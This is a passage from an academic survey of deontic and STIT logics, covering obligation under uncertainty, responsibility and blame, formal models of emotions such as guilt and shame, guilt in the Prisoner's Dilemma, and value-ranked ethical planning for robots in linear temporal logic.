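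One objection to actualism is that it lets Procrastinate escape an obligation through his own laziness. An objection to possibilism is that if he accepts, as possibilism requires, the worst outcome follows. The actualists Jackson and Pargetter think that he ought to accept and write, even though he ought not to accept. They must therefore reject the inheritance principle behind Ross's paradox. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, trace the debate to an argument in deontic logic that utilitarianism is incoherent. They also discuss a third view, securitism, on which an agent ought to do the best it can now make sure of, so Procrastinate ought to accept if he could make sure of writing the review by forming a firm plan today.

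If a ranking of histories defines conditional obligation, both answers are true. He ought to accept, because he accepts in the best history overall. But given that he will not write the review, he ought to decline, because he declines in the best history where he does not write it. As with the dog and the warning sign, the remaining dispute is whether he may treat his own future failure as a fact when deciding what to do.

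### What the agent knows

Dominance ignores what the agent knows, as Horty showed with three puzzles. Somebody places a coin on a table and covers it. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins 10 euros and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in how much the agent gets for refraining. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, compare two kinds of obligation in these cases:

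| Payment for refraining | Objective obligation | Subjective obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | Bet, and win | None |
| 10 euros | Get 10 euros, by betting correctly or refraining | Refrain |
| Nothing | Bet, and win | Bet, on either side |

The objective obligation is Horty's. The outcome of each bet is already settled when the agent chooses, unlike in the first gambling example. In the first puzzle, the only optimal choice is to bet on the side the coin shows. Whichever side that is, the agent ought to bet, and it knows this, although betting is risky. In the second puzzle, the agent has no obligation to refrain, even though refraining is sure to pay as much as a correct bet. In the third, the agent knows that it ought to win but does not know how.

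For subjective obligation, one action is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. In the first puzzle, betting on heads gives 10 or 0, betting on tails gives 0 or 10, and refraining gives 5 in both cases, so no action dominates. In the second, refraining dominates both bets. In the third, both bets dominate refraining, but neither guarantees a win, so the agent ought to bet but has no obligation to win.

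Horty solved the puzzles differently, by adding types of action, such as "betting on heads", that an agent can perform at more than one moment. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca proposed the simpler approach in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, and their 2019 paper proves completeness for it. They assume that agents know nothing beyond what their own choices guarantee. A driver therefore can never know whether the other driver is swerving at that very moment, even if he can see it.

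### What the agent believes

Subjective dominance often doesn't determine what an agent ought to do. In the miners' puzzle, leaving both shafts open does not dominate blocking one, because blocking the right one would save more miners. The rescuers therefore have no subjective obligation to leave both open. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third kind of obligation, which depends on probabilities. An agent "doxastically" ought to see to it that φ if φ follows from every action that maximises expected value according to the agent's beliefs.

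The main example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach but deadly after a recent meal. The patient has eaten an hour ago, but the chart contains a mistake and the anaesthetist does not know about the meal. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. In the model, she considers it 90 per cent likely that his stomach is empty:

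| Action | Empty stomach (0.9) | Recent meal (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has eaten. She has no subjective obligation either way, because each action is better in one of the two cases. Doxastically, she ought to give it, and she knows that she ought to. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take this as a good reason to excuse her.

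The excuse is not very convincing with these numbers. A doctor who accepts a 10 per cent risk of killing a patient looks reckless. In the model, a death is only as bad as a successful preparation for surgery is good, so she ought to give the anaesthetic whenever she thinks the patient's stomach is more likely than not to be empty. If death had a value of −100, giving the anaesthetic would have an expected value of −9.1, and she ought to withhold it. If she were also 99.9 per cent confident in the chart, the expected value would be about 0.9, and the excuse would be convincing.

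The 2021 logic calculates the expected value of each action from the agent's probabilities conditional on performing that action. An agent's choice can therefore count as evidence about facts that the choice does not influence. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen construct a version of the hospital case in which the doctor subjectively ought to give the anaesthetic but doxastically ought to withhold it.

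The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box, which contains a thousand euros. A predictor with 90 per cent accuracy has put a million euros in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking both boxes dominates, since it gives you a thousand euros more whatever is in the closed box. But the expected value is 900,000 euros for taking only the closed box and 101,000 for taking both. If value is money, you subjectively ought to take both boxes and doxastically ought to take only the closed one. Anyone who thinks it is rational to take both will want a different rule for expected value.

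### Three kinds of responsibility

Broersen distinguishes three kinds of responsibility for an outcome. An agent is causally responsible if it brought the outcome about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. Guilt involves attributing such responsibility to oneself, and a planner may try to avoid guilt in advance.

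Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, defined active causal responsibility for φ simply as [i]φ. By this definition everybody is responsible for whatever is settled, including past wars. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) therefore requires that the agent could have prevented φ. Iᵢφ means that i intends φ:

| Responsibility for φ | Active | Passive |
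|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ |
| Motivational | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ Iᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ Iᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ |

Agents are actively responsible for their contributions and passively responsible for their omissions. For example, a bystander who could have stopped a fire but let it burn is passively responsible for the damage.

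Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that the new condition is lenient on blameworthy agents. It requires that the agent could have guaranteed ¬φ, which makes it stronger than the deliberative condition. Suppose a gunman kills a man while a second gunman stands by and could have fired instead. The first gunman could not have guaranteed the man's survival, so under the new condition he is not even causally responsible for the death, although the second gunman never fired. Under the deliberative version of [i]φ, he is correctly classed as causally responsible, because the death was not settled.

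Another problem is that, in the models, an agent that intends φ also intends everything it knows must accompany φ. So if a pilot intends to bomb a factory and knows that this will kill the people next door, the models imply that he intends to kill them. Many ethicists and lawyers distinguish between intended and foreseen harm, but the logic can't do so when the agent is certain of the harm. Logics of goals had the same problem, because they implied that a dentist's patient who wants a filling and knows it will hurt also has the pain as a goal.

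### Praise and blame

An agent deserves praise for seeing to something it ought to see to, and blame for bringing about the opposite. In the 2023 logic, the amount depends on two scales. The first is the kind of obligation, from strongest to weakest:

1. Both an objective and a subjective obligation.
2. Only a subjective obligation.
3. Only an objective obligation.
4. No obligation, and so no praise or blame.

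The second scale is the kind of responsibility. Praise or blame is low if the agent is only causally responsible, middling if it is also informationally responsible, and high if it is motivationally responsible as well.

Applying these definitions to the anaesthetist gives different results for the death and for the injection, assuming that she intended to give the anaesthetic:

| | The patient's death | Giving the anaesthetic |
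|---|---|---|
| Did she see to it? | Yes | Yes |
| Could she have knowingly prevented it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did she see to it knowingly? | No | Yes |
| Did she see to it intentionally? | No | Yes |
| Did she have an objective obligation to prevent it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did she have a subjective obligation to prevent it? | No | No |
| Blame | Low, at level 3 | High, at level 3 |

The low blame for the death seems reasonable, or perhaps still too harsh. The high blame for the injection seems unreasonable, because the only thing wrong with the injection was the danger she didn't know about. Under the definitions, blame depends on whether she knew what she was doing, but not on whether she knew that it was wrong.

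The 2022 logic includes doxastic obligations, which helps only partly. She doxastically ought to give the anaesthetic and does so knowingly and intentionally, so she deserves the highest degree of praise. But because she objectively ought to withhold it, she also deserves the highest degree of blame for the same act. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen note that different combinations of obligations could raise or lower praise and blame, but give no rule for how. A natural rule would give doxastic obligations priority whenever the agent's beliefs are justified, which would also require a logic of justification.

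The definitions also assign no responsibility to a nurse who wrote the wrong figure on the chart. The nurse did not see to it that the patient would die, because the anaesthetist could still have withheld the anaesthetic. A correct chart would not have guaranteed the patient's survival either, because the anaesthetist could still have given the anaesthetic.

### Which completeness results hold

The 2023 logic has a sound axiom system, but its completeness is an open question. The obstacle is the axiom that if an agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ, then it is not the case that the agent objectively ought to see to it that ¬φ. The axiom is valid because an action that is at least as good as another at every moment the agent considers possible is also at least as good at the actual moment.

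Without this axiom, Ramírez Abarca proves completeness for a wider class of models, in which each history has two unrelated values, one for objective and one for subjective obligation. An agent in such a model may objectively have to save a life and subjectively have to let the person die, even if it knows all the relevant facts. These models make the proof possible, but they no longer represent a single standard of value applied with different amounts of information.

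The 2021 logic of belief has a similar limitation. Its axiom system is complete and decidable for models with three separate values, one for each kind of obligation. But in models with only one value, the axiom linking objective and subjective obligation is valid and does not follow from the system. The system is therefore incomplete for the models the logic started from, including the one for the anaesthetist.

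## Guilt, reproach and other emotions in logic

Logicians who formalise emotions such as guilt and reproach mostly draw on appraisal theory, the psychological theory that people's emotions result from how they evaluate a situation. They assess, for instance, whether an event is desirable, how likely it is and who caused it. In *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions*, Lorini gives the example of a person who thinks about winning a lottery, finds the prospect desirable and so feels intense hope.

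Appraisal theorists disagree about what this evaluation is. Some hold that a person is happy that φ if she believes φ and desires φ, while others replace the desire with a belief that φ is good for her. The first view suits logicians better because their languages already have separate operators for belief and desire.

### Twenty emotions from the OCC model

Computer scientists most often use the appraisal theory that Ortony, Clore and Collins published in 1988, known as OCC. It distinguishes 22 emotions by what a person evaluates. People judge events by how desirable their consequences are, actions by whether they meet certain standards, and objects by how appealing they are. *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions* (Adam, Herzig and Longin, 2009) defines all of these emotions except love and hate, which concern objects and would require a modal logic that can describe the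 properties of individual things.

The definitions use three main operators. Belᵢ φ means that agent i is sure that φ, Probᵢ φ means that i considers φ more probable than ¬φ, and Desᵢ φ means that φ is desirable for i. An agent "expects" φ if it considers φ probable but is not sure of it. Joy and hope then become:

Joyᵢ φ = Belᵢ φ ∧ Desᵢ φ

Hopeᵢ φ = Expectᵢ φ ∧ Desᵢ φ

Six other emotions follow the same pattern:

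| Emotion about φ | What the agent believes | What it finds desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | It is sure of φ | φ |
| Distress | It is sure of φ | ¬φ |
| Hope | It expects φ | φ |
| Fear | It expects φ | ¬φ |
| Satisfaction | It is sure of φ and once expected φ | φ |
| Fear confirmed | It is sure of φ and once expected φ | ¬φ |
| Relief | It is sure of φ and once expected ¬φ | φ |
| Disappointment | It is sure of φ and once expected ¬φ | ¬φ |

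Four more emotions concern other people's fortunes. Fred is happy for Mary when she wins a thousand dollars because he believes that she has won, believes that she wants the money, and finds it desirable for her to believe she has won. If he found her believing this undesirable, he would resent her win. The other two emotions are feeling sorry for someone who suffers a misfortune and gloating over it.

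Pride, shame, admiration and reproach concern actions. An agent feels pride if it believes that its action had an ideal result that had seemed unlikely beforehand. Shame requires a result that the agent's ideals rule out. Admiration and reproach are the same attitudes towards somebody else's action. The last four emotions are combinations, for example remorse, which is shame plus distress, and anger, which is reproach plus distress.

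Adam and colleagues require the result to be unlikely because people often obey the law without feeling proud. But this condition excludes too much. By this definition, you can't reproach a habitual liar for a lie you fully expected, or be angry about it.

The logic has some sensible theorems. Agents always know what they feel, and anyone who remembers hoping for φ and then learns whether φ is true feels either satisfaction or disappointment. In the corresponding theorem for fear, the agent should feel either relief or confirmed fear, but the printed formula has the negations the wrong way round.

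Another theorem, which is harder to accept, is that an agent cannot hope that φ and fear that ¬φ at the same time, because φ and ¬φ cannot each be more probable than the other. It follows that nobody can hope to win a lottery. A player who wants to win only fears losing, since she expects to lose.

The operator for desire obeys the rule of necessitation, so every tautology is desirable. Every agent also believes every tautology, and therefore feels joy that it either rains or does not rain. Adam and colleagues do not mention this side effect. They state that an agent with no desires and no ideals feels no emotion, but their logic contains no such agent. Requiring that a desirable state of affairs be able to fail, as Jones and Pörn did for obligations, would solve this problem.

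Adam and colleagues acknowledge a more important gap, which is that their logic only partly captures responsibility. A woman who is proud of having saved a drowning child believes that the child would probably have died if she had not jumped into the water, and the logic cannot express this belief.

### Regret and the attribution of responsibility

Regret depends on the belief that another choice would have led to a better outcome. A person who bets on tails and sees the coin come up heads is distressed about losing, and she also regrets her bet because she believes that betting on heads would have won. Lorini and Schwarzentruber formalised regret in STIT logic, which represents an agent's alternatives explicitly. Satisfiability is undecidable in the full version with groups, so they looked for a smaller fragment that could still express such emotions. *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual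 emotions* (2011) extends such a fragment with knowledge operators to express regret and disappointment. Without these operators, the fragment has a finite axiom system and an NP-complete satisfiability problem.

Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, used STIT for moral emotions. Here the agent compares what happened with its moral values instead of its desires, and holds somebody responsible for the result:

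| | The agent holds itself responsible | The agent holds another responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **For violating a value** | Guilt | Reproach |
| **For fulfilling a value** | Moral pride | Moral approval |

In the example of the two robots and the blocked charger, suppose robot 1 leaves all the clearing to robot 2. Robot 1 values not exploiting its colleague, so it feels guilty if it believes it is responsible. But if reproach must be based on a value that the reproachful agent holds, robot 2 has no grounds for reproach yet. Robot 2 values charging its battery and not exploiting robot 1, and robot 1 has violated neither value. Robot 2 can reproach robot 1 only if it also values not being exploited.

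An agent may not know at first whether it is responsible, because that can depend on what others do at the same time. The logic therefore has separate operators for what an agent knows before it chooses, after it chooses but before it knows the others' choices, and after all the choices are public. A driver who stays on course may learn only at the last stage that swerving would have prevented a collision.

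### Shame and guilt

OCC has no separate emotion of guilt. Ortony, Clore and Collins regard guilty feelings as a mixture of emotions such as shame and regret. Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi (2009), in *Coping with shame and sense of guilt*, instead distinguish the two by whether the agent believes it could have avoided the violation. Both emotions involve a "Significant Other", somebody whose standards the agent wants to meet. An agent i feels guilt or shame about an action a, with respect to j, when it believes that

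- j is one of its Significant Others;
- the present situation violates j's standards;
- i has just done a.

An agent that has done a and believes a violation occurred feels guilty if it also believes that refraining from a could have avoided the violation, and ashamed if it believes that refraining would have made no difference. Miceli, whose psychological work Turrini and colleagues build on, compares a guilty person to a sharp knife and an ashamed person to a dull one.

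The main example is President Clinton, who in 1998 falsely denied his affair with Monica Lewinsky. He could have refrained from lying, so he feels guilty. He also feels ashamed, because nothing he does next can undo the violation.

Adam and colleagues use "shame" for nearly the opposite case. In one of their examples, a rich woman is ashamed when caught stealing clothes. She stole intentionally and could have refrained, so Turrini and colleagues would call her feeling guilt. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but it matters to anyone designing a program that has to recognise a user's shame.

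According to Turrini and colleagues, nobody with consistent beliefs can feel both guilt and shame about the same action with respect to the same person. Their formulas do not quite establish this. They give sufficient conditions for each emotion, but the proof works only if those conditions are also necessary.

The definitions also cover groups. Suppose two factories each dump enough waste into a river to kill all the fish. Neither could have saved the fish on its own, so neither feels guilty, though each may feel ashamed. Together they could have saved them, so they can be collectively guilty. Many people would want each factory to feel some guilt individually, but the definition does not allow that.

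### Intensity and coping

Under the definitions so far, an emotion is either present or absent. Logicians represent its strength by attaching degrees to the beliefs and desires behind it. Dastani and Lorini apply this approach to hope, fear, joy and distress in *A logic of emotions*. The intensity of hope, for example, rises with the strength of the expectation and of the desire. Each agent also has a tolerance level and starts to cope when a negative emotion exceeds it.

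Psychologists distinguish two kinds of coping. In problem-focused coping, the agent acts on the world, as when someone who feels guilty repairs the damage. In emotion-focused coping, the agent changes the attitudes that caused the emotion, as when she reconsiders whether she was responsible.

Suppose a delivery robot fears that its battery will run out. On scales from 0 to 10, it expects this with strength 6 and finds it undesirable to degree 8. If intensity is the product of the two, its fear has intensity 48. This exceeds the robot's tolerance of 40, so it has to cope. It can turn back and charge, or check its estimate of the remaining power. If the check lowers the strength of its expectation to 4, the intensity falls to 32 and the robot carries on.

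Emotion-focused coping can amount to self-deception. Turrini and colleagues model two personality types. An agent with high self-esteem copes with guilt by deciding that what it did was not so bad, or by no longer counting the offended person as a Significant Other. An agent with low self-esteem looks for an excuse and comes to believe that it could not have avoided the violation. By the model's definitions, this belief makes the agent ashamed. It then copes with the shame by giving up the belief, which brings the guilt back, so it can alternate between the two emotions without ever repairing anything. A designer who gives a robot guilt would do well to allow it only problem-focused coping.

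*Other-Condemning Anger = Blaming Accountable Agents for Unattainable Desires* (Dastani, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) describes a transport robot that arrives to collect a container and finds that another robot has removed it. The first robot is angry if the second frustrated a goal the first was committed to and could have acted otherwise. Unlike the definition in Adam and colleagues, this one does not require the second robot to have done anything improper or unexpected. Coping with anger involves other agents, and the first robot copes by asking for access to the container or by reporting the incident. A manager robot that depends on the first robot's deliveries can become angry on its behalf.

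Agents can also respond to emotions that others express. In *Modeling Affective Reaction in Multi-agent Systems*, Luo and Dastani (2022) specify these responses using the agent's values as the standard of appraisal.

*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, describes an agent that compares plans by the emotions it expects to feel afterwards. In one example, Max wants a chocolate and can get one only by stealing Mary's. He weighs the joy of eating it against the shame of stealing it, and if his desire is strong enough, he steals it despite his sense of honesty. In this model, an action is praiseworthy only if a value motivated it, but it is blameworthy whenever its effects threaten a value, whatever the motive.

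### Guilt in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lorini gives a formula for anticipated guilt in games. Each outcome has a payoff for each player and a degree of ideality. Each player i has a sensitivity to the norm, κᵢ, which is zero or more:

guilt = κᵢ × (the highest ideality i could have achieved, given what the others did − the actual ideality)

adjusted utility = payoff − guilt

The difference in brackets is the player's degree of responsibility, so a player loses no utility over a bad outcome it could not have improved. In Lorini's earlier theory, by contrast, an outcome's ideality affects an agent's utility whether or not the agent could have changed the outcome.

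People feel moral guilt when they violate their own standards. Economists more often model interpersonal guilt, which people feel when they hurt others or disappoint their expectations. Someone may feel moral guilt for cheating a partner even if the partner expected to be cheated and so was not disappointed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Without guilt, defecting is better whatever the other player does. Now let both players accept a fairness norm inspired by John Rawls, on which the ideality of an outcome is the payoff of the worse-off player:

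| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff | Ideality | Guilt | Adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 3κ | 5 − 3κ |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | κ | −κ |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if 3 > 5 − 3κ, that is, if κ > 2/3. Defecting against a defector is always better, because 1 > −κ. If both players have a sensitivity above 2/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one results depends on what each player expects the other to do.

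A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

3p − κ(1 − p) > (5 − 3κ)p + (1 − p)

p must be above 2/3 when κ = 1 and above 3/7 when κ = 2. Even for the most sensitive player, p must be above 1/4.

The third row of the table is odd because a player who cooperates and is exploited feels guilty. By defecting, the player could have raised the lower payoff from 0 to 1, and the formula makes no exception for cases where that payoff is the player's own.

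*Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) also considers an ideality based on Harsanyi, which in its simplest form is the sum of the payoffs. In this game the sum is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. Defecting against a cooperator now has an adjusted utility of 5 − κ, so cooperating is better only if κ is above 2. Defecting against a defector has an adjusted utility of 1 − 3κ, so cooperating is better if κ is above 1/3. A player with a sensitivity between 1/3 and 2 therefore defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. Rawls's minimum gives more plausible behaviour here, despite its odd third row.

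### Learning and evolution

Gaudou and colleagues built a simulation in which agents with different sensitivities to guilt play the game repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent records how often each partner has cooperated, but has no information about the partner's sensitivity. It learns by "fictitious play", treating the partner's past frequency of cooperation as the probability that the partner will cooperate next. It then makes the choice with the highest expected adjusted utility.

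Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) studied the long-term effects of guilt under the Rawlsian norm. Their populations mix agents with different sensitivities to the norm, who play repeatedly and learn by fictitious play. Lorini reports that, with learning alone, more sensitive agents gain more in the long run. Lorini also reports that evolution selects relatively high sensitivities when the researchers add replicator dynamics, in which types with above-average payoffs become more common.

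Two sensitive agents that settle on cooperation earn 300 points each in 100 rounds of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent with no sensitivity always defects. If a sensitive partner takes five rounds to learn this, the defector earns 120 points, 25 in those rounds and 95 in the rest, while the partner earns 95. Sensitive agents therefore do better overall only if they meet each other often enough.

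The advantage also depends on repeated play, because in a single encounter with a stranger, defecting always earns more than cooperating. O'Connor's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* reaches a compatible conclusion from other evolutionary models, in which guilt benefits individuals in the Prisoner's Dilemma if others reciprocate and punish. The simulations don't show that the disposition has to be guilt, though. Any motive that lowered the utility of exploiting a cooperator by the same amount, such as fear of a bad reputation, would lead to the same choices.

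### Causes and feelings

A common objection is that these definitions describe what causes an emotion and leave out the feeling. In Adam and colleagues' logic, joy is a belief combined with a desire, so a thermostat with suitable "beliefs" and "desires" would count as joyful.

Adam and colleagues reply that they model only how emotions arise, which has to come before any account of their effects. Meyer has proposed treating an emotion as a mental event and definitions of this kind as necessary conditions for it, so the emotion may involve more than the definition states. Dastani and colleagues answer that they want to model the function of anger, a specific type of response to a specific type of situation, and not its physiology. A functional model is enough for a robot that has to recover a container, but it gives no reason to think that the robot feels anything.

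Part of the objection does not depend on consciousness. Adam and colleagues assume that desires never change, and joy in their logic lasts as long as the belief and the desire do, whereas human joy fades. They list this among the shortcomings of their model. It matters even to a designer who only wants to predict how a user will behave an hour after hearing good news. The approach also excludes moods such as diffuse anxiety, which are not about anything in particular.

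### Guilt without believed wrongdoing

Another objection is that people feel guilty about things for which they do not blame themselves. Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* begins with Darin Strauss, who at eighteen hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades. Another driver felt guilty when a firefighter fell to his death trying to rescue him. Elvis Presley believed that he had caused the death of his stillborn twin by taking more than his share of nutrients in the womb.

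Whether these cases are counterexamples depends on how guilt is defined. If guilt requires a belief that one is morally at fault, all three are. Turrini and colleagues require only that refraining could have avoided a situation that violates somebody's standards, and Lorini's formula requires only that another choice would have led to a more ideal outcome. Strauss meets both conditions, since the girl would have lived if he had not driven down that road. But Elvis made no choice in the womb, so neither definition covers his guilt. They also don't cover the guilt that many Germans born after the Second World War feel about the Holocaust.

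The weaker definitions also do not fully account for differences between people. Zhao accepts that some people would feel guilty in Strauss's position and others would not. Lorini's κ can differ from person to person, but it scales all of a person's guilt by the same factor, so it cannot describe somebody who feels terrible about deliberate harm but feels no guilt about accidents.

Defenders of the view that guilt requires perceived wrongdoing have several replies. One is that Strauss feels "agent-regret", Bernard Williams's term for the regret of someone who caused harm without being at fault. Zhao argues that agent-regret is a kind of guilt. Another is that killing an innocent person is wrong even when accidental. Zhao answers that this reply cannot cover Elvis or the rescued driver, who were not doing anything at the relevant time.

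A more promising reply is that guilt requires only an intuitive impression of having done wrong, which can persist even when it conflicts with a person's considered beliefs. Someone raised as an Orthodox Jew who has given up the dietary laws may still feel guilty about ordering pork. The logics of emotion cannot represent this person because they define emotions by what an agent believes, and an agent with consistent beliefs cannot believe both that eating pork is wrong and that it isn't. It would be a modest change to add an operator for how things seem to the agent and use it in the definition of guilt.

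Zhao rejects this reply for cases such as Strauss's. He argues that guilt involves a sense that part of the self has been implicated in something bad. This would be harder to formalise, because these logics represent an agent only as an index on operators and cannot refer to the agent's parts.

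## Choosing plans by values in order of priority

Lorini's logic of evaluation ranks single situations, but a robot usually has to choose between plans, which lead through a series of situations. Two plans can reach the same result and still differ morally, as when a hospital robot delivers blood by asking people in the corridor to move or by blasting an air horn at them. Many values therefore apply to a whole sequence of actions, such as closing an outside door right after opening it in cold weather, or never doing anything dangerous.

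### Values about a course of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, expresses such conditions. Researchers widely use it to state goals and safety constraints for agents, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes. Plans are finite, so Grandi and colleagues use the version for finite sequences, LTLf. They evaluate formulas on a history, which records the state at each moment from 0 to k and the actions in between:

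| Formula | Reading | True at moment t if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | Next | t is not the last moment and φ is true at t + 1 |
| φ U ψ | Until | ψ is true at t or later, and φ is true at every moment from t until then |
| F φ | Eventually | φ is true at t or at some later moment |
| G φ | Always | φ is true at t and at every later moment |

F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates ⊤ U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. The printed definition of G omits the second negation, so it means "never φ". Under that definition, the value G ¬dangerous would require a robot to be dangerous at all times.

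The rule about the door is G((cold ∧ open) → X ¬open). A plan that ends with the door open on a cold day violates it, because a "next" formula is always false at the last moment of a history. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) also defines a "weak next", which is always true at the last moment. If the rule used that operator, the robot could comply by opening the door and stopping there.

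### From actions to values

An action theory specifies what actions do. For each action and each atomic sentence p, it gives one condition under which the action makes p true and another under which it makes p false. If neither condition holds, or both do, p keeps its truth value. In the example in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), somebody is blocking the way of a robot that delivers blood, and the robot has three actions:

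| Action | Effects |
|---|---|
| Ask | The person moves, but the delivery is delayed |
| Horn | The person moves but is annoyed; near the operating theatre, the noise is also dangerous |
| Move | The robot reaches its destination if nobody is in the way |

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It generates exactly one history from a given initial state, and the plan satisfies the values that are true at the start of that history. Away from the theatre, the plan "ask, then move" satisfies G ¬dangerous, G ¬annoyed and F destination, but not F(destination ∧ ¬delayed).

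### Moral conflict and contraction

An agent faces a moral conflict when no plan of any length satisfies all its values. Some conflicts depend on the initial state. A physical conflict arises from every initial state, as when a robot values visiting both floors of a building but also values never using the lift, the only connection between them. A logical conflict would arise whatever effects the agent's actions had, for example between "always keep the door shut" and "eventually open the door".

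The agent can respond by setting some values aside until a single plan can satisfy the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining set of values a contraction. Every plan yields one, the set of values it satisfies, so the agent needs to know which contractions give up as little as possible. A contraction is qualitatively minimal if no other contraction contains all its values and more, and quantitatively minimal if no other contraction has more values.

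Neither standard is enough. Suppose a robot has the values "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and can satisfy either but not both. Keeping only the first value and keeping only the second are both minimal by both standards, so killing somebody ranks no worse than leaving the door open. If the robot also values arriving on time, and killing would let it both shut the door and arrive on time, counting favours killing by two values to one.

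### Ranked levels of values

Grandi and colleagues adopt the philosopher Isaac Levi's idea that some values matter only as tiebreakers. They replace the single list with a value base (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ), a sequence of sets of values ordered from most to least important. With "do not kill humans" in Ω₁ and the other two values in Ω₂, the robot leaves the door open.

There are two ways to compare plans, which apply the earlier rules of inclusion and counting one level at a time:

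- **Qualitative ordering.** Find the first level at which the plans satisfy different sets of values. A plan is better if its set contains the other plan's set. If neither set contains the other, the plans are incomparable.
- **Quantitative ordering.** Find the first level at which the plans satisfy different numbers of values. The plan with the higher number is better.

If there is no such level, the plans are equally good. The orderings can disagree, as they do for these three plans for a night delivery:

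| Value | Level | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fire exit clear | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stay out of sterile rooms | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Never leave medicines unattended | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Make no noise | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Deliver on time | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the qualitative ordering, A is better than C, and B is incomparable with both. The second level can't make B comparable, because the plans already differ at the first. Under the quantitative ordering, A comes first with two values at level 1. B and C tie there with one each, and C ranks above B at level 2. If every level contained just one value, the two orderings would always agree.

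The qualitative ordering therefore leaves the robot with two undominated plans, A and B. One option is to let a person choose. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) calls this "conflict delegation", and defines a conflict as a situation where agents, given their beliefs, cannot identify a strategy that outperforms all the others.

### The level of morality

The agent's desires form an extra level in the value base, and its degree of morality, introduced earlier, is the position of that level. The blood robot has safety at level 1 and not annoying people at level 2, and it desires to reach its destination and to do so without delay:

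| Degree | Order of the levels | Choice away from the theatre | Choice near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desires, safety, politeness | Horn | Horn |
| 2 | Safety, desires, politeness | Horn | Ask |
| 3 | Safety, politeness, desires | Ask | Ask |

At degree 1 the robot endangers an operation in order to save time, so Grandi and colleagues would allow this robot only degrees 2 and 3. They suggest switching from degree 3 to 2 when a surgeon urgently needs the blood.

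That switch gives the right behaviour, but the model represents the urgency of the delivery by making the robot less moral. This is odd because the delivery is urgent for a moral reason, namely that a patient may die. A designer could instead add the value "urgent blood arrives without delay" between safety and politeness and keep the desires last, which would then be degree 4.

### How hard it is to find a good plan

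Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, because a program can write out both histories and check each value on them. The other problems are PSPACE-complete:

- deciding whether the agent faces a moral conflict;
- deciding whether a contraction is qualitatively minimal;
- deciding whether some plan up to a given length is better than a given plan.

Classical planning with a single goal is equally hard, so the values do not increase the worst-case complexity. But Grandi and colleagues concede that in practice a robot may often be unable to guarantee an undominated plan. Restricting the language might help. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) reduces planning for goals about the past to standard planning with polynomial overhead, and some values can be rewritten as such goals. For example, "never be dangerous" is equivalent to "at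 the end, the robot has never been dangerous".

The orderings also make choices easy to explain, since the reason for preferring one plan to another lies at the first level where they differ. For example, the robot waited because sounding the horn would have annoyed somebody.

### Plans whose outcome depends on others

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, add other agents, who act at the same time and share the same value base. In their example, a childcare robot called Rob distributes toys to Adam and Beth. The most important values require each child to end up with a toy. Property ranks next and forbids anyone to take a toy from somebody else. Equality ranks last and requires the children to end up with the same number of toys. Property is a rule about actions and must hold throughout, while the other values concern only the final state.

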